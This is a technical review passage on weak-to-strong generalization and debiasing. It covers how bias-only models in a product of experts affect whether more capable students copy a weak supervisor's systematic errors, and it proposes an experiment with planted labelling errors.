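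The number of labels also mattered. The student still beat its supervisor at the end of training with 2,000 labels, but not with 75. In a similar experiment with altered images of handwritten digits, the student's final gain was 2.4 points with 1,000 labels and 0.7 with 2,500, though results varied by more than a point between runs.

These results may overstate how well students resist a supervisor's systematic errors. Oh and colleagues' supervisor makes its mistakes mostly on examples where noise largely determines its guess, so its labels for the same hard clue often conflict. A grader that always favours a confident tone would give the student a consistent wrong pattern, which the student might learn early.

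### Knowledge as distinct from capacity

In these results, "more capable" can mean having a larger function space, which lets a student represent more errors, or having better prior knowledge, which makes the truth easier to find.

| Result | How the more capable student differs | What happens to the supervisor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks and reward models | Larger and with more pretraining, so both capacity and knowledge | Larger students repeat fewer |
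| Stanton and colleagues, group of teachers | More capacity, no pretraining | Overall copying hardly changes |
| Charikar and colleagues | Better features from pretraining | The student filters those it cannot represent |
| Li and Cai, with features added | Larger function space | The student inherits the same amount or more |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Larger function space | Depends on the number of labels |
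| Oh and colleagues | Larger function space, no pretraining | With abundant data, the student resists them early and copies them later |

The grading example shows how knowledge can help a student resist the length bias without extra capacity. Two students have the same capacity, and each has a single feature. One has quality, $u$, and learns $2u$ from the weak labels, for an error of 1. The other has only a blend of quality and length, $u + v$. It reproduces the supervisor's score of $2u + 2v$ exactly, for an error of 5, and even with true labels its error would be 4.5. In experiments with few training samples, Charikar and colleagues found that a less expressive model learned better features than a more expressive one, and they argue that the less expressive model should count as the stronger one.

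Moniri and Hassani describe two ways pretraining could help the student. It might give the student a penalty better suited to the task because it discourages irrelevant features more than relevant ones. Such a student can beat even a supervisor whose ordinary penalty is ideal. Pretraining might also teach the student a hard part that many tasks share. They show that, in a simplified neural network, the student can keep its own knowledge of this hard part while learning the easy, task-specific part from its supervisor.

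Burns and colleagues came close to testing knowledge separately from capacity. Before training reward models on weak labels, they gave students extra training on the conversation text, without showing them which replies people preferred. The models stayed the same size, but PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, which may have helped. The student in the AlexNet experiment also beat its supervisor, although it had seen no class labels during pretraining.

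EleutherAI compares a student's prior knowledge to a Bayesian prior. The labels favour the supervisor's rule, but the student starts out favouring the truth. In the earlier worked example, copying the supervisor lowered the loss by 0.25 nats per label in ordinary training and by 0.10 with a length-only bias-only model. Let $K$ be the logarithm of the student's initial odds in favour of the truth. A Bayesian learner choosing between the truth and the supervisor's rule would switch to copying after about

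$$n = \frac{K}{\text{loss saved per label by copying}}$$

labels. If $K$ is 1,000, it switches after about 4,000 labels in ordinary training and 10,000 with the bias-only model. Removing only one of the two biases would therefore delay copying of the other as well. Fine-tuning is not literally a choice between two rules, so these figures are only illustrative.

The dispute over more capable students is then partly over whether $K$ rises or falls with capability. It rises if pretraining improves a student's grasp of the task faster than its ability to predict the supervisor. That may be why larger students in the 2023 experiments repeated fewer errors, since their pretraining had not taught them to imitate small models. But Burns and colleagues warn that people may be easier for future models to imitate. If so, $K$ could be small.

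$K$ can also be negative if pretraining has taught the student the same mistake the supervisor makes. Early stopping and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model would then preserve the error. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that a negative $K$ could become more common when both supervisor and student are capable AI models.

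## The case for a better bias-only model

Which supervisor errors go uncaptured depends on the bias-only model, although the arguments for copying and for resistance are both based on a fixed set. If a length-only model misses a supervisor's preference for a confident tone, a developer can build one that captures both biases. On this view, developers should respond to more capable students by improving the bias-only model.

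The formula for the optimum shows what a perfect one would contain. Let $s(x)$ be the log-odds that the supervisor approves an answer, and let $t(x)$ be the log-odds the student ought to learn. The product leaves the student with $s - b$, so the bias-only model has to supply

$$b(x) = s(x) - t(x)$$

which is everything in the supervisor's verdict except the part due to the truth. Weak labels reveal only $s$, so a bias-only model trained on them needs some restriction to keep it from learning the truth as well. Hiding part of the input works when the developer already knows the bias. Since 2020, several groups have tried to do without that knowledge by limiting the model's size, its data or its choice of examples.

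### Enlarging the bias-only model

Sanh and colleagues tested how large a restricted model should be. They fine-tuned BERT models of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters on MNLI, froze each one, and trained a BERT-base student of 110 million parameters in a product with it. Up to a point, a larger restricted model made the student more robust and only slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary data. With the 41.4-million-parameter model, the student showed the reversal described earlier, scoring 97% on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule and 3% on pairs that follow it. As the restricted model improves, it gets fewer examples confidently wrong, and the student learns to do without the shortcut from those examples.

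With yes-or-no labels and a student that gives both equal probability, the gradient on an example equals the probability that the restricted model gives to the wrong label. The table shows the average gradient over all training examples.

| Restricted model | Gradient from examples it gets right | Gradient from examples it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right 67% of the time, 67% confident | 0.22 | 0.22 |
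| Right 90% of the time, 90% confident | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Right 90% of the time, 97% confident | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Raising the restricted model's accuracy from 67% to 90% removes about three-fifths of the gradient. In the last row, slight overconfidence makes the exceptions contribute more than three times as much gradient as all the other examples. The student can then lower its loss fastest by predicting the opposite of what the restricted model predicts. That would produce scores like 97% and 3%, though other explanations are possible.

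Exceptions were also scarce in a test with an artificial cue. Sanh and colleagues marked 20,000 MNLI examples with a prefix that usually gave away the label. The product of experts made the student less sensitive to the prefix, but as the prefix became almost perfectly reliable, exceptions became rare and the student's accuracy also fell.

A strong restricted model also deprives the student of valid evidence. Clark points out that debiasing methods of this kind effectively shrink the training set, because the student learns little from examples the bias already solves. Ideally, such an example would teach the student a lot about the right method and almost nothing about the shortcut. Clark argues that changing the loss can't achieve this, because it strengthens or weakens both effects together.

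As a partial remedy, Sanh and colleagues add the ordinary loss back with a weight of 0.3. On MNLI, this raised ordinary accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%, but accuracy on HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer fell from 56% to 41%. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 83.1 to 86.5 on ordinary questions and from 54.9 to 56.8 on passages with a distracting sentence added. Sanh and colleagues suspect that the restricted model had learned more useful information on SQuAD than on MNLI, so removing all of it did harm.

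With weak labels, the ordinary loss would bring back label errors along with the evidence. Suppose a weak label approves a long, bad answer, and a length-only model gives that approval 95% probability. The product gives an undecided student a gradient of 0.05 toward the mistake, and the ordinary loss adds another 0.15.

### Training the two models together

When a general-purpose model is trained alone and then frozen, nothing in its training discourages it from learning the task meant for the student. Clark and colleagues' mixed capacity ensemble trains a small and a large model jointly, so what one learns affects what the other needs to learn. Only the large model remains in use after training.

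For yes-or-no labels, let $b$ be the small model's log-odds, $m$ the large model's and $\pi$ the log-odds of the overall label frequencies. With $\text{CE}$ for cross-entropy, the loss on one example is

$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(\sigma(m+b+\pi),\,y\bigr) + 0.2\;\text{CE}\bigl(\sigma(b+\pi),\,y\bigr)$$

The separate $\pi$, or *class prior*, is the correction for unbalanced labels described earlier. The term with weight 0.2 scores the small model by itself. Both terms fall if the small model learns a pattern, but only the joint term falls if the large model learns it. The small model should therefore learn the simple patterns, while the large model has to learn the ones the small model can't represent.

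A calculation with a single cue shows that this incentive is weak. The cue matches the label 80% of the time, and the labels are balanced.

| Where the cue ends up | Joint loss | Small model's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Large model only | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.639 |
| Half of its log-odds in each | 0.500 | 0.544 | 0.609 |
| All of its log-odds in both | 0.615 | 0.500 | 0.715 |

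When the small and large models split the cue, the loss is only 0.009 higher than when the small model handles all of it. Training could easily stop at that split, and the large model would keep half of the bias.

Clark and colleagues therefore add a constraint that makes the two models' features independent once the label is known. They divide each model into a part that computes features and a final classifier. For every batch, they fit each classifier separately to predict the label as well as possible from its own features, then multiply the two predictions.

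The two models can no longer split a cue. If both sets of features contain it, each classifier uses it at full strength and the product counts it twice, as in the last row of the table. Training can avoid the double counting only by dropping the cue from one model, and dropping it from the large one raises the loss less. Each fit is a small logistic regression, and gradients pass through its solution to the features. This made training take between 1.3 and 2 times as long.

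Labels from a weak supervisor may not divide so cleanly. In the earlier example, the grader reacts to quality, length and tone together, and a separately fitted length classifier learns only about half of length's effect on the labels. The classifier and the large model together therefore fit the labels better if the large model still relies partly on length.

### How well the ensemble worked

Clark and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with a product that used a hand-built model of the known bias, which they treat as an approximate upper limit. Besides MNLI Hard, they used two main datasets:

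- VQA-CP asks questions about photographs. The most common answer to a given type of question differs between training and test, so that "white" might be the usual colour in one and "black" in the other.
- ImageNet animals has six classes, such as fish and dogs. The hardest test images are those where fewer than 5% of small patches point to the right class, usually because the background is misleading.

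In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy where the bias misleads, and the second is accuracy on data like the training set.

| Dataset | No debiasing | Mixed capacity ensemble | Hand-built bias-only model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7% / 77.0% | 68.4% / 74.0% | 70.3% / 70.8% | 85% |
| MNLI Hard | 75.6% / 84.3% | 77.6% / 83.3% | 79.8% / 76.9% | 47% |
| ImageNet animals | 78.4% / 90.7% | 80.0% / 90.1% | 87.7% / 78.4% | 17% |

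The last column shows how much of the hand-built model's gain the ensemble achieved on data where the bias misleads. The share ranges from most of the gain on VQA-CP to about a sixth on ImageNet animals. The ensemble always lost less accuracy on ordinary data than the hand-built model did, and Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because it removes only part of the bias.

The independence constraint mattered most on VQA-CP, where it raised accuracy on questions where the bias misleads from 37.3% to 66.1%. Without the constraint, accuracy was about 20 points worse than with no debiasing at all. Letting the small model rule out very unlikely answers at test time raised accuracy further, to 68.4%. This helps because the small model also learns legitimate patterns, such as that "How many" questions call for a number. On ImageNet animals, the constraint lowered accuracy by about a point. Clark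 and colleagues think this happened because the model could fit nearly every training label, so fitting the classifiers separately no longer worked.

The method was sensitive to the choice of small model. As described earlier, training a small model alone and then freezing it did not work. When Clark and colleagues instead trained two models of the same size together, results were often worse than with no debiasing. The model meant to be limited often matched or beat the other on ordinary data, so it had probably learned complex patterns too. The loss encourages this because it rewards the small model for learning any pattern it can represent, including the right way to do the task.

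Less extreme choices also failed. For ImageNet animals, the small model branched off from the large model's early layers. A branch after the first block of layers worked best, one after the second worked slightly less well, and one after the third made results worse. On MNLI, branches from BERT's third and sixth layers gave no improvement. Clark and colleagues suspected that even BERT's lower layers could represent too much, and used a small bag-of-words model without BERT's pretraining instead.

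### Limiting data instead of size

A bias-only model can also be as large as the student if it is trained on very little data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) fine-tuned one copy of BERT-base on 2,000 MNLI examples and used it as the bias-only model for another copy. They chose the number of examples and epochs so that the bias-only model got 60% to 70% of unseen training examples right and assigned a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions.

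The method assumes that BERT learns shortcuts first. To check this, Utama and colleagues appended a number to 30% of MNLI hypotheses, and in most of these the number indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored almost 100% on test data where the number always indicated the correct label and almost 0% where it always indicated a wrong one.

With real shortcuts, training in a product of experts with this bias-only model raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.9% using a hand-built word-overlap model. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.3% on the test set where guessing from the claim alone fails, slightly less than the 66.2% reached using a hand-built model.

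The same bias-only model seemed to pick up both of MNLI's known shortcuts. Across ten runs, it correctly classified 79% to 85% of the pairs that a simple word-overlap model got right, and 56% to 59% of the rest. It also correctly classified 72% to 77% of the pairs that a hypothesis-only model got right, and 48% to 50% of the rest. One further run learned nothing and guessed at random.

Wider coverage may also help on other data. Utama and colleagues tested MNLI-trained students on four other datasets for the same task, using a different debiasing method, which lowers the student's confidence on biased examples. Targeting word overlap alone improved accuracy on two datasets and reduced it on the other two. The general bias-only model improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

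The student again lost valid evidence, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, 2.2 points lower than with the hand-built model. Utama and colleagues recovered 1.2 points by multiplying the bias-only model's log-odds by a factor that declined from 1 to 0.8 during training, but accuracy on HANS fell by 1.7 points. In a paraphrase experiment that used reweighting instead of a product, the student fell back to the level of ordinary training when the factor declined to zero. The student could still learn the shortcuts at the end of training.

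This approach is attractive for capable students because the bias-only model grows with the student. But it works only if the bias-only model learns the shortcut from a few examples before it learns the task, and a much stronger pretrained model may learn the task first. In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, students' accuracy often rose early and fell later as they fitted the supervisor's errors. A copy of such a student, trained on a few weak labels, would mostly capture the student's existing ability to find the right answers. The product would then remove the truth and leave many of the errors. The method might still work for errors that students fit quickly, such as those that follow length.

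### Choosing what the bias-only model learns from

Later methods control which examples the bias-only model trains on. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) attached a small bias-only model to the third layer of BERT-base and trained both together, using reweighting and noise instead of a product. Examples where the main model gave the correct label a probability below 0.5 counted less in the bias-only model's training, so it learned mainly from easy ones.

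Removing this rule made the bias-only model more accurate and the main model worse. On FEVER, the bias-only model's training accuracy rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it got right with high confidence rose from 16% to 28%. The main model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.9% on ordinary data and from 63.8% to 60.3% on the harder test. For MNLI, the main model's accuracy on HANS fell from 71.2% to 64.6%. A bias-only model that learns too much can therefore reduce the main model's robustness as well as its accuracy on ordinary data.

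Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) removed exceptions from the bias-only model's training set in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*. The main model still trained on everything. One of their datasets involves judging a person's age from a photograph, and gender predicts age in 99% of the training images. Dropping 80% of the exceptions raised the main model's accuracy on balanced test data from 62.1% to 79.4%. Also dropping 80% of the images that fit the bias lowered it to 69.1%, because the bias-only model needs enough examples of the bias.

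That test relied on knowing which images were exceptions. To find them automatically, Lee and colleagues trained five models briefly and dropped every image on which at least three gave the correct label a probability below 99%. This filter raised the debiasing method's accuracy from 69.2% to 75.1%, though it missed about a quarter of the exceptions. The models also relied on different signs of gender, such as hair or lips, so each model captured only part of the bias.

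*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains the bias-only model on generated images that contain the bias. The method then runs that model on the real training images, treating those it classifies correctly as following the bias and those it gets wrong as exceptions. The exceptions can't interfere with the model's training because it never trains on them.

These filters can help a bias-only model capture the main bias more cleanly without helping it capture more of the supervisor's errors. Lee and colleagues keep the examples that are easy for briefly trained models. If a supervisor also makes mistakes that follow a subtler rule, the filter may discard the examples that would reveal that rule.

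The student may not use a shortcut even when one is available. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) reports that neither a partial-input model nor a low-capacity one accurately predicts how the main model handles many supposedly biased examples. Down-weighting those examples can waste useful training data. But when the main model behaves differently from a bias-only model, it may still be relying on some other bias.

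In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) act on this by comparing which words influence the predictions of the bias-only model and the student. If the same words matter to both, the student trains mainly with the product of experts, and otherwise mainly with the ordinary loss. For students trained on MNLI, this method matched the 68% that the plain product of experts scored on HANS and raised ordinary accuracy from 81.1% to 82.8%.

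Hand-built models also did better in their FEVER results. With a mix of the product and the ordinary loss, a claim-only bias model gave 65.2% on the harder test, and a small general-purpose one gave 62.6%. Both figures varied by more than two points between runs. If a developer knows the supervisor's weakness, a bias model designed for it may still be the better choice.

### Whether errors are simpler than the task

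Most of these methods assume that biases are simple. Clark defines simpler patterns as those a model with fewer parameters can learn. According to the 2020 paper on mixed capacity ensembles, some biases may be complex, but these should do less harm "because models will be less prone to fit to them".

That is plausible for a fixed student such as BERT-base. If a pattern is too complex for the student to learn, it doesn't matter that the bias-only model misses it. But a much stronger student could learn the same pattern easily.

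Suppose a weak supervisor grades mathematical proofs. The numbers below are invented and give the size of the smallest model that could learn each pattern from the grades.

| Pattern in the supervisor's grades | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Favours long proofs | 1 million |
| Favours a confident tone | 5 million |
| Rewards valid reasoning | 50 million |
| Accepts a theorem used outside its conditions | 80 million |

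A bias-only model with 10 million parameters captures the supervisor's preferences for length and tone. A student with 60 million parameters can learn to recognise valid reasoning but not the supervisor's mistake about theorems, so debiasing works well. A student with 200 million can also learn the mistake. Enlarging the bias-only model to 80 million would capture the mistake, but it would capture valid reasoning too, so no size captures all of the errors and nothing else.

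The example assumes the student learned everything from the grades. A student that understood the theorem from pretraining might recognise the misuse and resist the supervisor's mistake. The lower error agreement of larger students is consistent with that. But the experiment with the opinion in the prompt suggests that even a complicated rule can be easy to follow if the student already has a feature that summarises it, such as a good model of how the grader thinks.

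Size may not be the right measure of simplicity. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) trained a deep and a shallow network in a product of experts and found that the deeper one learned the bias. On images of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the digit, a network with three hidden layers relied on colour, while one with a single hidden layer relied more on shape. Their theory is that deeper networks favour features with fewer dimensions, such as colour.

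They then froze the deep network and used it as the bias-only expert for a new network, which also learned from the shallow network's predictions. When 1% of training images were exceptions to the bias, the new network scored 85.2% on digits with random colours, compared with 50.3% for ordinary training. On a dataset of distorted photographs, the deep network was not enough by itself, and the new network scored 81.6% on images that followed the bias and 35.7% on those that contradicted it. Adding the shallow network's predictions raised the second figure to 39.5% but lowered the first to 69.5%.

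### Whether the bias-only model can keep up

The two capacity studies from 2020 changed the bias-only model but did not scale the student. Sanh and colleagues varied the bias-only model and kept BERT-base as the student. Clark and colleagues redesigned the bias-only model's training and used one student for each main dataset: BERT-base for MNLI, ResNet-18 for the animal dataset, and LXMERT (a model pretrained on images and captions) for VQA-CP. Neither study measured whether a larger student would have learned more of the errors that the bias-only model missed, or whether a larger bias-only model would then have helped.

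One possible explanation for their failures is that the bias-only model was too close to the student in size. It had 41.4 million parameters, 38% as many as BERT-base. If the ratio is what matters, a larger student could work with a proportionally larger bias-only model.

The trouble may instead be that the bias-only model learned the task. The formula for the optimum supports this explanation, because the part of the truth that the product removes depends on what the bias-only model has learned, not on the size of the student. The maximum useful size of the bias-only model would then depend on the task and the labels. A larger student could learn more of the errors that the bias-only model misses, but enlarging the bias-only model to capture them would also remove more of the truth.

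Weak supervision lowers the limit on the bias-only model's size. Sanh and colleagues' restricted model could grow too large to be useful even though its labels were correct. When the labels come from a small model, another model of similar size may be able to reproduce nearly all of them, right and wrong. In a product of experts with such a model, the student would learn mainly from the labels that the bias-only model fails to predict, many of which may be random errors.

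A bias-only model can still improve without gaining skill at the task if it gets information about the supervisor's errors, either from a sample of correct labels or from a developer who notices a bias. Both sources depend on someone detecting the errors, which is hardest where the student is more capable than the people checking it.

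## What would show whether debiasing weakens as students improve

A direct test would train increasingly capable students with the same bias-only model. Among the supervisor errors that this model misses, it would count how many each student repeats. No published study seems to have done this with weak labels. Two studies from 2019 trained different students with the same bias-only model, but on correct labels.

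### One bias-only model, several students

He and colleagues trained three students on MNLI. The simplest, DA, compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in order, and BERT-base also has extensive pretraining. The table shows how well each student recognised HANS pairs that are not entailments despite their shared words. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the three types of pair in HANS.

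| Student | No debiasing | Product with a hypothesis-only model | Product with hand-built features, including word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 | 5.2 | 40.1 |
| ESIM | 3.5 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| BERT-base | 6.7 | 48.1 | 57.7 |

A hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, so the middle column shows results for a bias it misses. BERT did best in that column by a wide margin, but it should have done worst if more capable students learned more of what the bias-only model misses.

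That is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. DA can't distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor", so it was unlikely to do well on such pairs under any training method. He et al. also trained BERT for eight epochs with the product and four without, and the extra training may explain some of its gain. In Clark et al.'s 2020 comparison, using a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by only 1.2 points.

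Results from another test in the same study suggest the opposite. The test adds a phrase such as "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, so a model that relies on negation tends to answer "contradiction". Without debiasing, BERT's F1 on the true entailments was 2.4, compared with 12.0 for ESIM and 17.4 for DA. After debiasing with the hypothesis-only model, whose input includes the negation, the scores were 7.3, 22.8 and 11.8 respectively. BERT, the most capable student, was therefore the most easily misled, though He and colleagues warn that the odd phrases may confuse models in other ways.

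When the bias-only model captures a bias, debiasing seems to work at least as well with stronger students. Clark and colleagues (2019) used the same word-overlap model to debias two students. Accuracy on HANS rose from 50.6% to 53.7% for a recurrent network without BERT's pretraining, and from 62.4% to 67.9% for BERT. Stronger students also lose less accuracy on ordinary data. When He and colleagues used the hand-built features, accuracy on MNLI fell by 2.8 points for BERT, 9.2 for ESIM and 13.4 for DA. They suggest that a simple student can't learn much beyond what the bias-only model has already learned.

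These comparisons all change the architecture and the pretraining together, so they can't show which one matters. Later papers rarely vary the student, so most of them don't measure the effect of its size. Modarressi and colleagues, for example, used BERT-base throughout "to allow a fair comparison against other debiasing methods".

### Shortcuts and model size

More studies have measured how model size affects shortcut learning when no bias-only model is used. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared the base and large versions of three pretrained models after ordinary training on MNLI.

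| Model | MNLI accuracy, base / large | HANS accuracy, base / large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.5% / 85.7% | 63.8% / 70.4% |
| XLNet | 86.6% / 89.3% | 71.2% / 76.7% |
| RoBERTa | 87.4% / 89.9% | 72.0% / 80.0% |

Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large added 6.6 points on HANS, almost as much as the 7.2 points BERT-base gained from training in a product of experts with a word-overlap model. Some of this improvement is general skill, since the larger versions made 13% to 20% fewer errors on ordinary MNLI as well as 18% to 29% fewer on HANS.

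Liu and colleagues debiased only BERT-base, so they did not test whether the larger models benefit as much. Their results are also relevant to improving a bias-only model. When they multiplied together three bias-only models, covering word overlap, hypothesis cues and sentence length, accuracy on HANS fell to 61.5%, below the score without debiasing. Combining three separately debiased students gave 72.5%.

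Larger models may also gain less from debiasing. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) changes the training data instead of adding a bias-only model. It reports gains on HANS of up to 13.3 points, but only 2.9 for RoBERTa-large, which already scored 75.7%. A smaller gain could mean that the larger model is harder to debias, or only that it had less bias to remove. An experiment on this question therefore has to measure the remaining errors as well as the improvement.

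In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested how the size of image and language models under ordinary training affects accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst, often the group that contradicts a shortcut. Larger models did no worse on that group and sometimes did better. Among pretrained models, larger ones did consistently better on the worst group in MNLI and in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

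Earlier work found that very large models do poorly on rare groups, in settings where the researcher knows which group each example belongs to. Pham and colleagues studied settings where group membership is unknown. Training with a bias-only model falls between these two cases, because the bias-only model gives a rough indication of which examples contradict the shortcut. The reassuring result from Pham and colleagues may therefore not extend to debiased students.

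### Weak labels and stronger students

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* studies weak labels and shortcuts together, but it does not use a bias-only model. It varies the share of examples that contradict the shortcut, both in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. In its theory, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor when the two shares are equal. The gain tends to shrink as the shares move apart, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels.

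Experiments with five pretrained vision models and four image datasets mostly followed this pattern. When the supervisor had learned from data with a strong shortcut, training the student on a more balanced set of images reduced the student's gain. One likely reason is that the supervisor makes most of its mistakes on images that contradict the shortcut, so a balanced set contains more wrong labels.

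The theory can't show whether students resist shortcuts better as they improve, because it defines a stronger student partly as one whose features separate the shortcut from the task more cleanly.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained students of several sizes on multiple-choice questions labeled by a supervisor, the smallest model in each family. Their results show whether weak labels lower larger students' scores more. In the OLMo2 family, students trained on weak labels scored 0.6 points lower than students trained on true labels at 1 billion parameters, 4.5 points lower at 7 billion and 6.5 points lower at 13 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the difference was 2.7 points at 0.6 billion and 1.0 at 14 billion, with no upward trend in between.

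Only one of the two families fits the view that stronger students lose more to weak labels. The labels contained natural errors of every kind, and the study did not separate the errors a bias-only model could have captured from the rest.

### An experiment with two planted errors

A researcher can make that separation by planting the errors. Suppose the task is to judge answers to science questions, half of which are right. The researcher generates the weak labels from a rule. The simulated supervisor approves every right answer and rejects every wrong one, with two exceptions:

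- One answer in five is long, and length alone makes the supervisor approve 90% of the wrong ones.
- One answer in five contains a hidden pattern, which has the same effect independently.

The supervisor is then about 84% accurate. The bias-only model sees only length, so it captures the length error and misses the pattern.

The pattern's complexity should be adjustable. For example, the researcher can choose $k$ marker words and count the pattern as present when an odd number of them appear in the answer. The student only has to notice one word when $k=1$, but when $k=4$ the researcher can balance the data so that no three of the words help predict whether the pattern is present, and the student has to combine all four. A second kind of pattern should depend on knowledge that a well-pretrained student may already have, such as whether the answer mentions an element discovered after 1900.

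Clark and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a small version of this comparison. They added misleading colours to images of handwritten digits. When the background colour alone indicated the label, ordinary training lost 28 points of accuracy once the colours became random. When the label depended on a pair of colours in separate stripes, it lost 6 points. But one task had ten classes and the other had four, so the complexity of the cue may not explain the whole difference.

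The formula for the optimum predicts what students with unlimited data and a perfect ability to judge answers would do in the planted-error experiment. "Repeats" means error agreement on mistakes that only one of the two cues caused.

| Student | Training | Repeats length errors | Repeats pattern errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent the pattern | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 90% |
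| Cannot represent the pattern | Product | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Can represent the pattern | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Can represent the pattern | Product | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The product adds 10 points of accuracy for the less capable student and 8 for the more capable one. Someone who measured only this gain would conclude that debiasing works almost equally well for both, although one student repeats no pattern errors and the other repeats all of them. The experiment therefore needs to measure error agreement separately for each kind of planted error. A test set of 10,000 answers would contain about 720 mistakes of each kind, enough to measure each rate to within about four points.

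A third measurement, used by Sanh and colleagues, is the correlation between the bias-only model's loss and the student's loss across examples. A high value means the two models do badly on the same examples. In this experiment, it would show whether the student still learns the captured errors or over-corrects for them. The researcher should compare each model's answers with the truth and calculate the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. Otherwise the losses would be correlated simply because both models make their mistakes on wrong answers. The correlation is of little use for studying pattern errors, because the bias-only model doesn't make them.

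### What each view predicts

If more capable students learn the remaining errors, they should repeat the pattern error more often as capability rises, while still rarely repeating the length error. The increase should appear earlier for simple patterns than for complex ones.

If capable students resist errors, they should repeat fewer of both kinds, even without the product. The knowledge-based pattern is the most informative case because a student that already represents the relevant fact and still judges the answers correctly is resisting the error, whereas a student that ignores a four-word pattern may have failed to find it.

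To test whether a better bias-only model can keep up, the researcher should compare the length-only model, a model given both cues, and general-purpose models of different sizes. Some of the general-purpose models should stay the same size for every student, while others grow in proportion to the student. If this view is right, some bias-only model should keep pattern errors rare at every student size without making the student worse at judging answers that contain neither cue. The view fails if every general-purpose model large enough to learn the pattern has also learned to judge the answers. Success with the model given both cues would be weaker evidence, because a developer would have to know about the pattern already to build it.

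Copying might also fall and then rise as students become more capable, if they resist errors until they can model the supervisor in detail. Testing only two or three student sizes could easily miss that reversal. The sizes tested should start near the supervisor's and extend as far as the budget allows.

### Other explanations to rule out

A more capable student can make fewer errors because its accuracy ceiling is higher, which can look like resistance to the supervisor's errors. To account for this, the researcher should train a copy of each student on true labels and subtract the copy's error rate from the student's on the same questions. The difference is the error caused by the weak labels.

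Training length can also affect the comparison, because larger models may start fitting the supervisor's errors after fewer examples. Comparing students only at the end of training could then make the larger ones look more prone to copying those errors, while stopping early could hide the copying. The researcher should save each student at many points and compare the students twice, once after the same number of examples and once at the same training loss.

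The number of labels can also change the result, since a student with few labels may not have enough evidence to learn a complex pattern. Each comparison should therefore use several dataset sizes. It should also be repeated, because scores on test sets such as HANS vary a lot from run to run.

Separating capacity from knowledge requires two series of students. One would use models of different sizes trained on the same pretraining data, and the other would use checkpoints of a single model saved at different stages of pretraining. If copying changed only in the first series, capacity would be the more likely cause.

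Planted errors are more regular than a real supervisor's, so a follow-up should add the same two errors to labels from a small language model. In that follow-up, examples that contradict each cue should be equally common in the supervisor's and the student's data, because a mismatch alone can reduce the student's gain.

### Why the experiment needs true labels

Without true labels, a researcher can't tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Li and Cai prove this with an example in which two different truths produce exactly the same observations. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The supervisor's score is

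$$g = 2u + z + v$$

The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. The correct score is either $0.5u + v$ or its negative, $-0.5u - v$.

| | Truth is $0.5u + v$ | Truth is $-0.5u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | $1.5u + z$ | $2.5u + z + 2v$ |
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | $1.5u + z - v$ | $2.5u + z + v$ |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
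| Student's gain over the supervisor | −1 | 3 |

In the left column, the supervisor scores $v$ correctly, so the student loses something valuable by leaving it out. In the right column, the supervisor scores $v$ backwards, so leaving it out removes part of the error. The inputs, the supervisor's scores, the student's answers and its training loss are the same in both columns. Any method that uses only these must produce the same assessment of the student in both columns, and that assessment will be wrong in one of them.

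A second supervisor doesn't help. Li and Cai add one whose scores are $-2u + z - v$. The best training labels mix the first and second supervisors' scores 5:3 under one truth and 3:5 under the other. Under either truth, an even mix makes the student's mean squared error 0.25 higher than the best mix would.

A single correct score would identify the truth in this example, because the two possible truths always have opposite signs. Real problems have many more possible truths. In general, adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the weak labels unchanged. This holds for any kind of student, although Li and Cai's other results assume a linear one.

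The same ambiguity affects a bias-only model, because weak labels can't show how much of a supervisor's preference for long answers is justified.

Choosing settings also requires true labels. In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues tuned their method on development data from the same distribution as the test data, where the bias is misleading. They call this "not an ideal solution", because it gives the method some information about the bias it is supposed to discover. To limit the problem, they set the weight on the small model's loss, their main setting, to 0.2 for every dataset. They did not tune on HANS.

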